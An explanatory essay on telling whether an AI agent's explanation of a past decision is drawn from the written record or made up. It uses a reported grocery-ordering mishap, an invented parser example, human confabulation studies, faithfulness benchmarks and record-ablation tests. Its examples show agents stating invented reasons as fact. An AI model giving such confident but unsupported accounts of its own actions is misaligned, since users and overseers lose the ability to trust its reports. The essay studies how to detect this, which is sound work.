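# Is a model's account of past reasoning inferred from the record or made up?

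## What a model has to go on when asked why a past decision was made

Language models are programs that continue whatever text they receive. Companies now build them into agents, systems that can also search the web, buy things, edit files and write code, often over many sessions. People who use agents often want to know why an agent deleted a file, say, or chose one supplier over another. The model's later explanation is its *account* of the decision. The *record* is everything written down about the decision that the model could consult, such as transcripts, logs, notes and summaries. The model may draw its account from the record or make it up, and both kinds of account read alike.

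*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a grocery order from November 2026. Matt Smith, a tech investor, gave his AI agent a photo of a shopping list and ended up with 72 eggs. The agent could state that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart that Smith then checked out. When Smith demanded an explanation, it replied in part, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. When Smith pointed out that his list had no line for eggs, it replied, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

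The remark about the missing note is an *abstention*, an answer that the record gives no reason. If stated as fact, the misread line would be a *confabulation*, which is a reason offered as fact, without intent to deceive, that neither the record nor access to the original process supports. The closing apology sounds like the most candid of these replies, but it is no better supported than the misread line. The fruitless search for a note shows only that nobody wrote a reason down, and there may still have been one.

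The most immediate source the agent could have used to answer Smith is its *context*, the text that the model processes while it produces a reply. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. If the decision and the reasons for it are still in the context, the model can copy or paraphrase them. There may also be stored material outside the context, such as a notes file or an order history, but the agent has to find and load it before it can affect the answer.

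The model also has general knowledge from training. It resides in the model's weights, the numerical values that training sets, and it covers why people tend to do things: shoppers buy eggs in bulk to bake, and programmers drop components that crash. None of it concerns this particular order. It is nevertheless enough to produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, which is why a gap in the record so rarely leads to silence. (Whether a later answer can also read internal states left over from the earlier computation is a separate question, and one that takes a look inside the model to answer.)

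The record often lacks the reasoning behind the decision. Many models write out working text before they reply, and many products drop that text from the conversation afterwards. When a history grows too long, the software around the agent may use *compaction*, replacing the history with something shorter, often a summary, so that the agent can continue. If the summary keeps a decision but omits the failed test that led to it, the next session has no record of why the decision was made. For some choices, the reasoning was never written down, because the model went straight to one option without writing about the alternatives.

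In a new session, the model is in much the same position as a colleague who joined the project this morning and is reading its files. The colleague would probably mention not having been there when the decision was made, but the model's answer may leave this out.

### A running example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An agent is writing a program that has to read large data files. It needs a parser, a component that turns a raw file into structured data. The record contains:

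- notes that list parsers A and B as the candidates;
- a log in which A runs out of memory on a 2 GB file;
- a commit (a saved change to the code, with a short message) that reads "Use B".

Several sessions later, the user asks why the project uses B. The model replies that it chose B because A ran out of memory and B had the better licence.

Neither reason appears in the record, which includes the crash but nothing that connects it to the choice. Even so, the memory problem is a *supported inference*, a reason that is not in the record but that the record makes clearly more likely than its rivals. One of the two candidates failed on the kind of file the program has to handle, and the other went into the code. The inference could still be wrong, because the agent may have settled on B before it ran the test. A careful reader would compare the times of the log entry and the commit.

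But the record contains nothing about licences. The model probably based that claim on the general fact that programmers often choose between components by licence. It states the claim in the same sentence as the memory problem, with the same confidence. A user who looks up the crash and finds it in the log would be mistaken to trust the rest of the sentence too, though they have some reason to.

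### Support, record dependence and process faithfulness

Researchers who evaluate an account may be asking about any one of three relations, and they can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Support* is how well the text of the record backs a claim in the account. Anyone with both texts can judge it without running the model. *Record dependence* is whether the account changes when someone changes or removes the relevant part of the record, so testing it requires asking the model again. *Process faithfulness* is whether the reason given influenced the decision. Testing it requires evidence about the original decision. For example, a tester could rerun the decision without the crash and see whether the agent still picks B.

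Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose an engineer deletes the crash from the log and repeats the question, and the model still replies that A ran out of memory. Parsers are known for running out of memory, so general knowledge was enough to produce the claim. Suppose also that the agent had picked B because the user's template already used it. The original log supports the memory claim, but the claim has neither record dependence nor process faithfulness.

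Suppose the notes also contain the line "check both licences", and the model cites B's better licence only when that line is in the record. The account then depends on the record, but the line does not show which licence was better or that anyone checked. If licences played no part in the choice, the account is false even though it depends on the record.

A faithful reason can also have no support in the record. Suppose the agent did reject A over its licence, but the software then discarded the working text where it did so. A later session guesses from general knowledge that the licence was the reason, and happens to be right. Nothing in the record supports the claim, and no edit to the record would change it. This is still confabulation under the definition above, because the term concerns the grounds for a claim, not its truth.

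People also confuse all of these properties with whether the reason is correct about the world. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model try to speed up programs by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that translates code for the processor. The model had to state how each choice would help. The choices improved performance 72% of the time, but the stated mechanism matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case the model proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

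The pattern reversed when the same approach was applied to tuning neural network training, where the model could observe the process far more directly. The actions helped 60% of the time and the explanations fitted 90% of the time. Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points in these figures, and the two tasks differed in more than how much the model could see. The experiment also did not test process faithfulness. A mistaken idea about cache misses may well have guided the choice of instruction, in which case the explanation was faithful but false. The results do undermine judging an explanation by its coherence, because the required output format made the explanations coherent in every round, even when they were wrong.

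### Written reasons, unwritten reasons and no reason

The best answer a model can give depends on whether anyone wrote the reason down at the time. If someone did, the model should find and report it, and it can fail by missing or misreading it. If there was a reason but nobody wrote it down, the model can at best offer a supported inference, labelled as one, or abstain. For example, if a licence problem appeared only in discarded text, the model cannot recover it by reading the record more carefully.

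Sometimes there was no specific reason. The agent may have taken B because it came last in a list, or put four cartons in a cart because four is a common number of things to buy. Any specific reason the model then gives is false, and the right answer is that there was none. (A user can also ask about a choice the model never made.) A record without a reason looks the same whether the reason went unwritten or never existed, and the egg order could be either case. Smith's objection ruled out one explanation, but the conversation gives no way to decide among the others.

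### Confabulation in people

The word *confabulation* comes from the study of patients with memory disorders. *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* (Scientific American, 2014) describes Mr. K., a 73-year-old with Alzheimer's disease in a home in Cologne, who told a nurse about a wonderful weekend in Hungary with his wife. She had died five years before, and he had not left the home in months. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch called this "honest lying". Such inventions tend to follow a pattern. *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026), a review of how people remember their own actions, discusses patient B.E., a shopkeeper who used to earn extra money by taking stock for other shops. After a brain aneurysm he repeatedly recalled recent stocktakes that had never happened, often in shops where he had never worked. These false memories were typical of his old life, and the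 licence in the parser example is typical in the same way.

Healthy people do something similar when they explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. Shoppers also favoured the right-most item in a study of nightgowns with 378 people.

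In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which would nudge them towards a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, so they had the relevant record, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

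Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who are asked why they made a choice apply a theory about what usually causes such a choice, rather than recalling how they decided. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, tested this. Participants read a long file on a job applicant and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, and then asked participants how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed what the effects would be.

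For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated .98, so the participants' accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge. For the remaining ratings, the participants' reports had almost no relation to the true effects, with correlations between −.31 and .14, and the outsiders again gave much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard also suits language models. If a different model with the same record gives an equally good account, there is no sign of *privileged access*, meaning an ability to report on oneself using information that an outside observer of one's text lacks.

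Adair and Spinner (1981) criticized these studies in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, arguing that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. They also objected to the comparison with outsiders. This is a fair objection, since someone who knows the answer and someone who guesses well can say the same thing. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the detail under study.

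*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent philosophical reply, holds that the stocking study does not discredit introspection about deciding. On this view, the study concerned the causes of the decision, not the deciding itself, and its interpreters confused introspection with reasoning and looking back. This may well defend introspection successfully, but it does little to support accounts of past decisions, because anyone who asks for such an account is asking for looking back and reasoning about causes.

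### Switched faces and switched jam

The stocking result has another limit. Position clearly swayed the shoppers as a group, but no one can show that any particular shopper's reason was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

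Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

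The photograph in the participant's hand is a record of the choice. The experimenters altered this record and the participant's account changed with it, so the account had record dependence but could not have been faithful. Record dependence therefore doesn't show that an account is true, because a person or a model can follow a false record as closely as a true one.

Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a switch, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulations too. But a few of their participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile that the woman in the new picture did not have. This is some evidence against going that far, because those reasons kept some trace of the real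 decision.

### Where a memory came from

People also make mistakes about where their memories came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge whether they saw, heard, read or imagined something. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry on the subject that a memory typically carries no label giving its source. People infer the source from the memory's features, such as how much visual detail it has, and they sometimes get it wrong. For example, people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remember hearing that he broke it, because they reasonably inferred that it broke and later mistook the inference for something they had been told.

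An agent's notes can go wrong in a comparable way, through a different mechanism. Suppose the model saves its answer about the parsers to the notes file. In the next session, it reads that B had the better licence, with nothing to show that the claim was made up in an earlier session. Repeating the claim would now be faithful to the record. This is *source confusion*, which means mistaking a claim that came from elsewhere for something one established oneself. Unlike a human memory, a notes file could have a source label for every claim if somebody added them.

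### Deciding again instead of remembering

The experiments described so far mostly concern reasons. *I would not have done that* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can remember the decisions themselves, minutes later and with money or points at stake, using data from 500 people across three experiments. In the first, 300 participants searched a grid for hidden black squares while trying not to touch white ones. A little over two minutes after that round, the researchers showed them where the black squares had been and offered a bonus for repeating their original guesses, including the mistakes. Participants had touched an average of 13.8 white squares in the original round, but touched 8.6 in the repeat.

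The other two experiments, with 100 people each, used a game in which one of three boxes held gems and the others held worthless stones. Each box showed the number of items inside. One position never contained gems, but the players did not know this. When players were later asked to repeat their choices, they got about two thirds right. They did better on choices that had found gems (70% against 63% in one experiment, 69% against 62% in the other), and where the researchers asked about confidence, players were also more confident when they correctly recalled a success.

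The errors are more informative than the averages. When players had found gems but forgot which box they had picked, they named the position that never had gems about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Across all misremembered choices, they named the remaining box with the higher number about 65% of the time. These were sensible choices, but the players had not made them. Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember deciding, what they believe they would have decided and what they would decide now. People may do this by making the decision again and reporting the result, which works as long as their way of deciding has not changed but fails once they have learned something new.

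A language model could take the same short cut. With the same weights and a similar description of the problem, it may well choose parser B again and give a reason for it without using the record of the original choice. The answer would be correct and would look like memory. Mazor and colleagues point out that researchers studying people's memory for actions have long had to deal with this problem, usually by having participants do arbitrary things, so that nobody can work out the answer from what they would normally do. A test of the parser agent would need a record of a choice that is similarly hard to guess, such as keeping A despite the crash because the user had asked for it. A model that made the decision again would then probably name the wrong parser as well as the wrong reason.

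## Comparing the account with the record, sentence by sentence

The simplest way to check an account is to look in the record for the passage that supports each claim. Researchers who study automatic summaries have worked on a very similar task for years, because a summary should not add anything to the document it shortens. They call added material *hallucination* and have produced error categories, automatic checkers and tens of thousands of human labels.

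Unlike a good summary, which contains only what is in the document, a good account of a decision may have to go beyond the record, because the best available explanation is sometimes an inference.

### Misused material, added material and false links

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished two kinds of hallucination, and later work still uses the distinction. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source, sometimes contradicting it. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the source does not contain. One article in the study reported that the Conservatives had picked Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. A system that called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor made an intrinsic error, and a system that gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel made an extrinsic one.

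Maynez and colleagues' annotators found hallucinated words in 73% to 79% of the one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote for BBC articles. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning that they added information that was not in the article. The rate for the journalists' own summaries was 77%, because journalists often add true background that the article leaves out. Information missing from the source can therefore be true, although over 90% of the hallucinations from the best of the four systems were wrong. These systems are long obsolete, but one of the study's rules still matters here. The study did not count anything that a reader could infer from the article as a hallucination.

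In the parser example, the licence claim is clearly extrinsic. The claim about the memory crash is harder to classify, since the model added only the causal link.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) presents a benchmark that sorts errors in summaries into seven types. One is the *discourse link error*, a wrong causal or temporal connection between statements. In the paper's example, a summary puts human trials of a vaccine before the sequencing of the virus's DNA, but the source gives the opposite order. This is the central type of error in accounts of decisions, because giving a reason asserts a causal link.

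Early automatic checkers were bad at catching such errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found that the scores of two question-based checkers correlated negatively with human judgements of discourse errors, which also include wrong pronouns. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) compared three other metrics on the same benchmark, and they also generally did worst on discourse errors. A checker that looks for matching facts can find both halves of a false "because" in the record and miss that nothing there connects them.

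### Splitting, finding, judging and adding up

Most checking procedures have the same four steps. The first is to split the account into single claims. The model's answer about the parsers, that it chose B because A ran out of memory and B had the better licence, contains five:

1. The agent chose B.
2. A ran out of memory.
3. The crash was a reason for choosing B.
4. B had the better licence.
5. The licence was a reason for choosing B.

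A careless split produces only claims 1, 2 and 4. The explanations themselves then go unchecked, and the account looks better than it is.

There is some evidence that splitting helps. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker that their company sells. It breaks each claim into parts and has several models check them. On long news articles paired with multi-sentence summaries, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, judging each summary whole, caught 21. The checker was right on 15 claims that this model got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time. But splitting can also make a checker too strict. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same component model. In a sample of its mistakes, it had often rejected a claim that was a fair paraphrase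 or had done so over a trivial missing detail.

The next step is to find the passages that bear on each claim. The log entry is enough for claim 2, but claim 3 needs the notes, the log, the commit and their times. If the search misses the passage that records a reason, that reason will look invented. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found that locating the evidence took their human annotators more time than anything else, so they built a tool that highlights likely passages.

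The next step is to judge the claim, and the usual standard is *entailment*. A passage entails a claim if the claim is definitely correct given the passage, and contradicts it if the claim is definitely incorrect. If the passage does neither, the claim is *neutral*.

The last step combines the judgements into a score, most simply the share of claims that have support:

support score = supported claims ÷ all claims

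On a strict reading, the record supports claims 1 and 2, so the account scores 2/5, or 40%. If the memory inference also counts, it scores 60%. Some benchmarks are stricter. In FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document, a response counts as accurate only if all its informative claims are grounded (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). The parser account fails that test because of the licence.

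Adding correct details can easily inflate an average. Ten more from the log would raise the model's score on the strict reading from 40% to 80%, even with the same invented reason still in the account. Vague answers also score well. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". That reply is fully grounded, so they use a separate check to disqualify replies that do not address the request. A scorer for accounts of past decisions would need an exception to this rule, because abstaining is the right answer when the record contains no reason.

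### Entailment models, question-based checks and language-model judges

Three kinds of checker automate the judgement. One kind, the entailment model, is usually a small classifier trained on sentence pairs labelled by people. It needs little compute and returns a verdict or a probability for each pair.

Question-based checkers generate questions from the account, answer them from the record and compare the answers. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, their scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with human judgements of faithfulness, against 0.43 for entailment. In one summary, a South Yorkshire coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The checker generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the expected answer, coal, so the invented cause was never checked. Somebody would have to make sure that the checker also generates a question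 about why the mine collapsed.

Language-model judges are general-purpose models instructed to decide whether evidence supports a text. They need no special training and now do best on many tests. They can also process a whole record and a whole account at once, which helps when the evidence for a claim is spread across the record.

Model judges still agree only modestly with people. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were grounded. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which agreed with the humans 76% and 72% of the time, respectively. A judge that called every response grounded would have scored 79% but caught no errors, so they selected judges using a measure that gives both classes equal weight. Their figures imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 69 grounded ones.

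Judge models also tend to rate their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average in an earlier version of the benchmark, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). It is therefore better to check an account with a different model from the one that wrote it.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers by how well they decide whether a document logically supports a statement. It covers 11 datasets, with 29,320 claims in the test portion. Since some datasets consist mostly of supported claims, the ranking uses balanced accuracy:

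balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Guessing scores 50%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) lists GPT-4 at 75.3% and reports 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter checker trained to write out its reasoning before its verdict. Without the reasoning, the same model scored 57.5%. By November 2026 the top two systems were GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max, both at about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson give their own score a margin of about one point either way, so small differences near the top mean little.

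GauntletScore's results also varied widely between datasets. It scored 91% on a dataset of steps in models' reasoning, but only 60% on one with questions from experts, where the other leading systems did equally badly. Across all 11 datasets, it accepted 82% of supported claims and rejected 77% of unsupported ones.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the labels, since people disagree about them too. Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 summary sentences in FRANK as factual or not, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when all three found an error, the kappa for its type was only 0.39. Benchmark builders then often reduce finer judgements to a yes or no. One collection described in *Averaging Bias* (2026) treats expert annotations as scores between 0 and 1 and calls a summary faithful only if most annotators gave it a 1,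 so a claim they thought was mostly fine gets the same label as an invented one.

The models that write the summaries still make many errors. In December 2025, the best model on FACTS Grounding was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 74.2% of responses accurate. GPT-5 reached 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, instead measures how often its own detector finds a hallucination in a model's summary of an article. In the October 2026 figures that Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

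Ding and colleagues counted unfaithful sentences rather than unfaithful summaries. They took documents from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark of summaries by modern models, had newer models summarise them as well, and labelled all the sentences themselves. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The three sets of rates are not comparable, because one unfaithful sentence makes a long response fail FACTS Grounding but barely changes a rate calculated by sentence.

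None of these tests requires a model to explain why somebody made a decision. The people who wrote the prompts for FACTS Grounding had instructions to avoid tasks that require logical reasoning or "interpretation of author intent". *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) similarly explains that it uses summaries because a model can take the information directly from the text without interpreting it. These choices are sensible for a benchmark because they make the labels more reliable. But they leave out claims about someone's reasons, which matter most in an account of a past decision, so the accuracy figures above are probably optimistic for such an account.

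### Supported inferences fail a strict test

Under strict entailment, the memory claim gets the same verdict as the licence claim. The record does not prove that the crash led to the choice, so the verdict is neutral, and a checker with only two labels marks the claim as unsupported. A user who relies on this checker will reject a good inference along with a made-up claim.

Some tests forbid inference. Vectara's instructions to models, for example, include "Do not infer", so even a good inference breaks the rules. When Vectara introduced its current test, it reported hallucination rates above 10% for several models that reason at length before they answer. Perhaps these models draw more inferences, but a single rate does not distinguish inferences from inventions.

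*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives some idea of how much a strict standard can matter. It examines label sources that compare an answer with a reference text when the question is whether the answer is true. These sources tended to mark correct elaborations as hallucinations. Removing the elaborations from the answers lowered the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. In an account of a past decision, though, the model may have made up even an elaboration that is true.

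Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, tested whether entailment models recognise what a text only implies. They built 40,000 statements about 10,000 short scenes and divided them into explicit, implied, neutral and contradictory. In one scene, a man reads the reviews of his research paper and then has to stuff himself with cheesecake, which implies that he did not enjoy the reviews. The researchers trained the same model separately on four standard entailment datasets. All four versions recognised over 90% of the explicit statements, but three recognised only 50% to 53% of the implied ones. The fourth, whose training data contained more implied statements, recognised 71%.

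Training on the new dataset largely fixed this, and the trained version labelled 88.5% of the implied statements correctly. So entailment models are strict at least partly because of their training examples. But the scenes in the dataset are about manners and conversation, and a model trained on them may do less well with commits and logs.

### Four grades of support

Two labels are too few for accounts of decisions. Four grades are enough to separate the claims in the parser example:

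| Grade | Relation to the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A passage gives the claim, perhaps in other words | A ran out of memory |
| Inferable | No passage gives the claim, but the record makes it clearly more likely than its rivals | The agent chose B because A ran out of memory |
| Merely compatible | The record neither supports the claim nor rules it out | The agent chose B because of its licence |
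| Contradicted | The record rules the claim out | The agent never considered A |

Ding and colleagues used a similar scheme to label 2,044 summary sentences. They found that the source explicitly supported 61% of them and implicitly supported 13%. Another 9% needed outside knowledge. For example, a source mentioned a golfer's green jacket, and the summary said the golfer had won the Masters Tournament, which is correct, but only a reader who knows golf can tell. A further 12% were fabricated, and a few contradicted the source.

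By their definitions, though, a sentence has implicit support only if the document logically entails it. The document does not entail the claim that the crash led to the choice of B, and adding general knowledge does not help, because no fact about parsers proves what one agent did. Taken literally, the scheme would class the claim as fabricated.

To grade reasons, a checker has to compare explanations. Suppose the crash was the reason. A log of a failed test and a commit that adopts the other candidate are then about what one would expect to find. If the agent had picked B because the user's template already used it, it would have had less cause to try A on a 2 GB file. Probability theory expresses the comparison as a rule for two rival reasons, R1 and R2:

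odds of R1 over R2 given the record = odds beforehand × (probability of the record if R1 ÷ probability of the record if R2)

A reason is inferable if the record raises its odds enough to put it clearly ahead of every serious rival. For a merely compatible reason, the fraction in brackets is close to 1, because the record would look much the same whether or not the reason was real. The licence sounds convincing because it was a plausible reason beforehand, but the record doesn't make it more likely.

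A claim's grade can change when more of the record is found. If the commit turns out to be older than the crash, the memory claim changes from inferable to contradicted, unless an earlier crash went unlogged. If someone finds a note that reads "A crashed, switching to B", the claim becomes stated.

How certain a sentence sounds can also affect its grade. Ding and colleagues told their automatic judges that a sentence may be less certain than the document, but that a more certain one may be a fabrication. "The agent chose B because A ran out of memory" is more certain than the record supports. "The log shows that A ran out of memory, which may be why the agent chose B" gives the same information but marks the inference, so even a strict checker would have little reason to object. If models always wrote this way, the grade "inferable" would be much easier to apply.

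### How reliably people and models can grade "inferable"

People can apply the grade fairly consistently with practice. In the study by Havaldar and colleagues, the six researchers practised on 16 examples and discussed the results, then labelled 200 statements, with three people labelling each. Their agreement on the four labels had a kappa of 0.71, and the majority label matched the dataset's label 93.5% of the time. But the researchers had written the definitions, and most of the scenes have one obvious reading. In a real project, graders also have to think of the rival reasons, and a grader who doesn't think of the template will overrate the memory claim.

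Models do worse. With eight worked examples in the prompt, six large models from 2023 and 2024 correctly labelled between 61% and 74% of the implied statements. Newer models are probably better at this, but tests by Ding and colleagues suggest the middle grades were still difficult in 2025. GPT-5 did well when the researchers removed the unclear cases and it only had to separate faithful from unfaithful sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 82.5%, it caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences, and 70% of the sentences it flagged were in fact unfaithful. All the models they prompted found few of the sentences that needed outside knowledge. The models classed most of these as faithful, possibly because they supplied the knowledge themselves without identifying it as outside knowledge.

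This error runs in the opposite direction from that of the entailment models. A standard entailment model tends to reject the memory claim along with the licence claim, and a language-model judge that knows how programmers choose components may accept both. Averaging the two would not help, because neither separates an inference from a plausible guess. It may help to have the judge name the rival reasons and quote the passage that favours one of them. For the licence, there is no such passage to quote. (Even a passage that supports the claim need not be one that the model used when it wrote the account.)

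Sentences graded as explicitly supported are the most dependable. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to web pages with background facts and kept only the sentences it classified this way. These made up over 60% of the total, and fewer than 4% of them were unfaithful. A user could therefore let a model approve the explicitly supported sentences and use the time saved to check the rest. This works only as far as the record is accurate, since an agent's own summaries may contain errors, and a claim that repeats an error would still count as supported.

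### Why most flags can be false alarms

When a checker flags a claim as invented, the chance that it is right depends on both the checker's accuracy and how common invented claims are. Suppose that 10% of the claims in a set of accounts are invented, and that a checker is right 80% of the time on invented and genuine claims alike. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 80 of the 100 invented ones and 180 of the 900 genuine ones, so only 80 of the 260 flagged claims, or about 31%, are invented.

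The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of claims that are invented, c is the share of invented claims that the checker catches, and f is the share of genuine claims that it flags by mistake. A claim that passes is less likely to be invented than one that is flagged. In this example, 20 of the 740 claims that pass, less than 3%, are invented.

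Real results can be similar. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of those and accepted 85% of the supported claims. Both rates are better than the imaginary checker's, but still only about a third of GauntletScore's flags were right. In FactCheck-GPT, another of the datasets, about three quarters of the claims are unsupported. GauntletScore was less accurate there, yet about 91% of its flags were right.

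How often the checker is right to flag a claim about a past decision depends on what users ask. If they mostly ask about reasons that nobody wrote down, and the model answers anyway, inventions will be common and most flags will be correct. If the reasons are usually in the record, most flags will be false alarms, and with a strict checker many of those will be supported inferences like the memory claim. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. They reduce false alarms by counting evidence against a claim only when two models agree, but this misses more unsupported claims than their strictest model does alone. For accounts of decisions, it may be better to keep the strict checker and treat a flag as a reason to grade the claim by hand.

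## Asking again after changing or removing part of the record

Even when the record supports a claim in the model's account, such as the reason about memory, the model may have produced that claim from general knowledge. Comparing the account with the record can't show whether it did, so someone has to ask the model again, usually after changing the record. This tests whether the account depends on the record, but not whether it accurately describes the model's past reasoning.

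### Asking the same question many times

The simplest test leaves the record alone. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model with nothing to go on may give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Ask the same question about ten times.
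2. Group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. The simplest version estimates p(c) as the share of answers with that meaning. If six of ten answers say the agent chose B because of memory, three because of the licence and one because of the user's template, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten give memory as the reason, the entropy is 0.

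Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. This means it rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that compared exact wordings reached 0.69. But the models answered from general knowledge, because they made too few errors to study when given the source passages. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works when there is a record to read.

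An account often contains several reasons, and each needs its own score. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It sorts 25 new answers by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy over those three groups.

High entropy is a good reason to doubt an account. But if general knowledge strongly favours one guess, every sample will contain that guess, so low entropy is a poor reason to trust it. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B answered each question ten times, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical all ten times.

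Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to catch such errors. They use *confabulation* only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however one phrases the question. Here, an invented reason counts as a confabulation whether or not it varies.

### Removing a passage, or the whole record

Suppose a tester asks why the project uses B rather than A 100 times with the full record, 100 times without the log entry about the crash, and 100 times with no record at all. The counts below are invented:

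| What the model can read | Answers giving the memory reason | Answers giving the licence reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 90 | 60 |
| Record without the log entry | 15 | 58 |
| The question only | 12 | 59 |

Deleting the log entry lowers the share of answers that give the memory reason by 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. How often the model gives this reason therefore depends on the record. The model still gives it in 15 answers without the log entry, so perhaps 15 of the original 90 answers did not need the entry either, though nobody can tell which ones.

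The model gives the licence reason 2 points less often, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so there is no sign of an effect. This result alone shows only that the licence reason does not depend on the crash entry. The reason might still come from another part of the record, but the last row makes that unlikely, because the model mentions the licence just as often when it has no record to read. A tester who had only resampled the answers and kept every reason that appeared in most of them would have accepted the licence reason.

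Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, add a fourth condition, in which the model sees only the passages that seem to matter. They then calculate two ratios:

sufficiency = (selected passages only − no record) ÷ (full record − no record)

necessity = (full record − selected passages removed) ÷ (full record − no record)

They apply sufficiency and necessity to the share of correct answers, but both measures can also be applied to the share of answers that give a particular reason. If the memory reason appears in 84 of 100 answers when the model sees only the log entry, the entry's sufficiency is 72/78, or 0.92. Its necessity is 75/78, or 0.96. For the licence, the full record adds only one answer in 100, so there is no effect to divide among the parts of the record.

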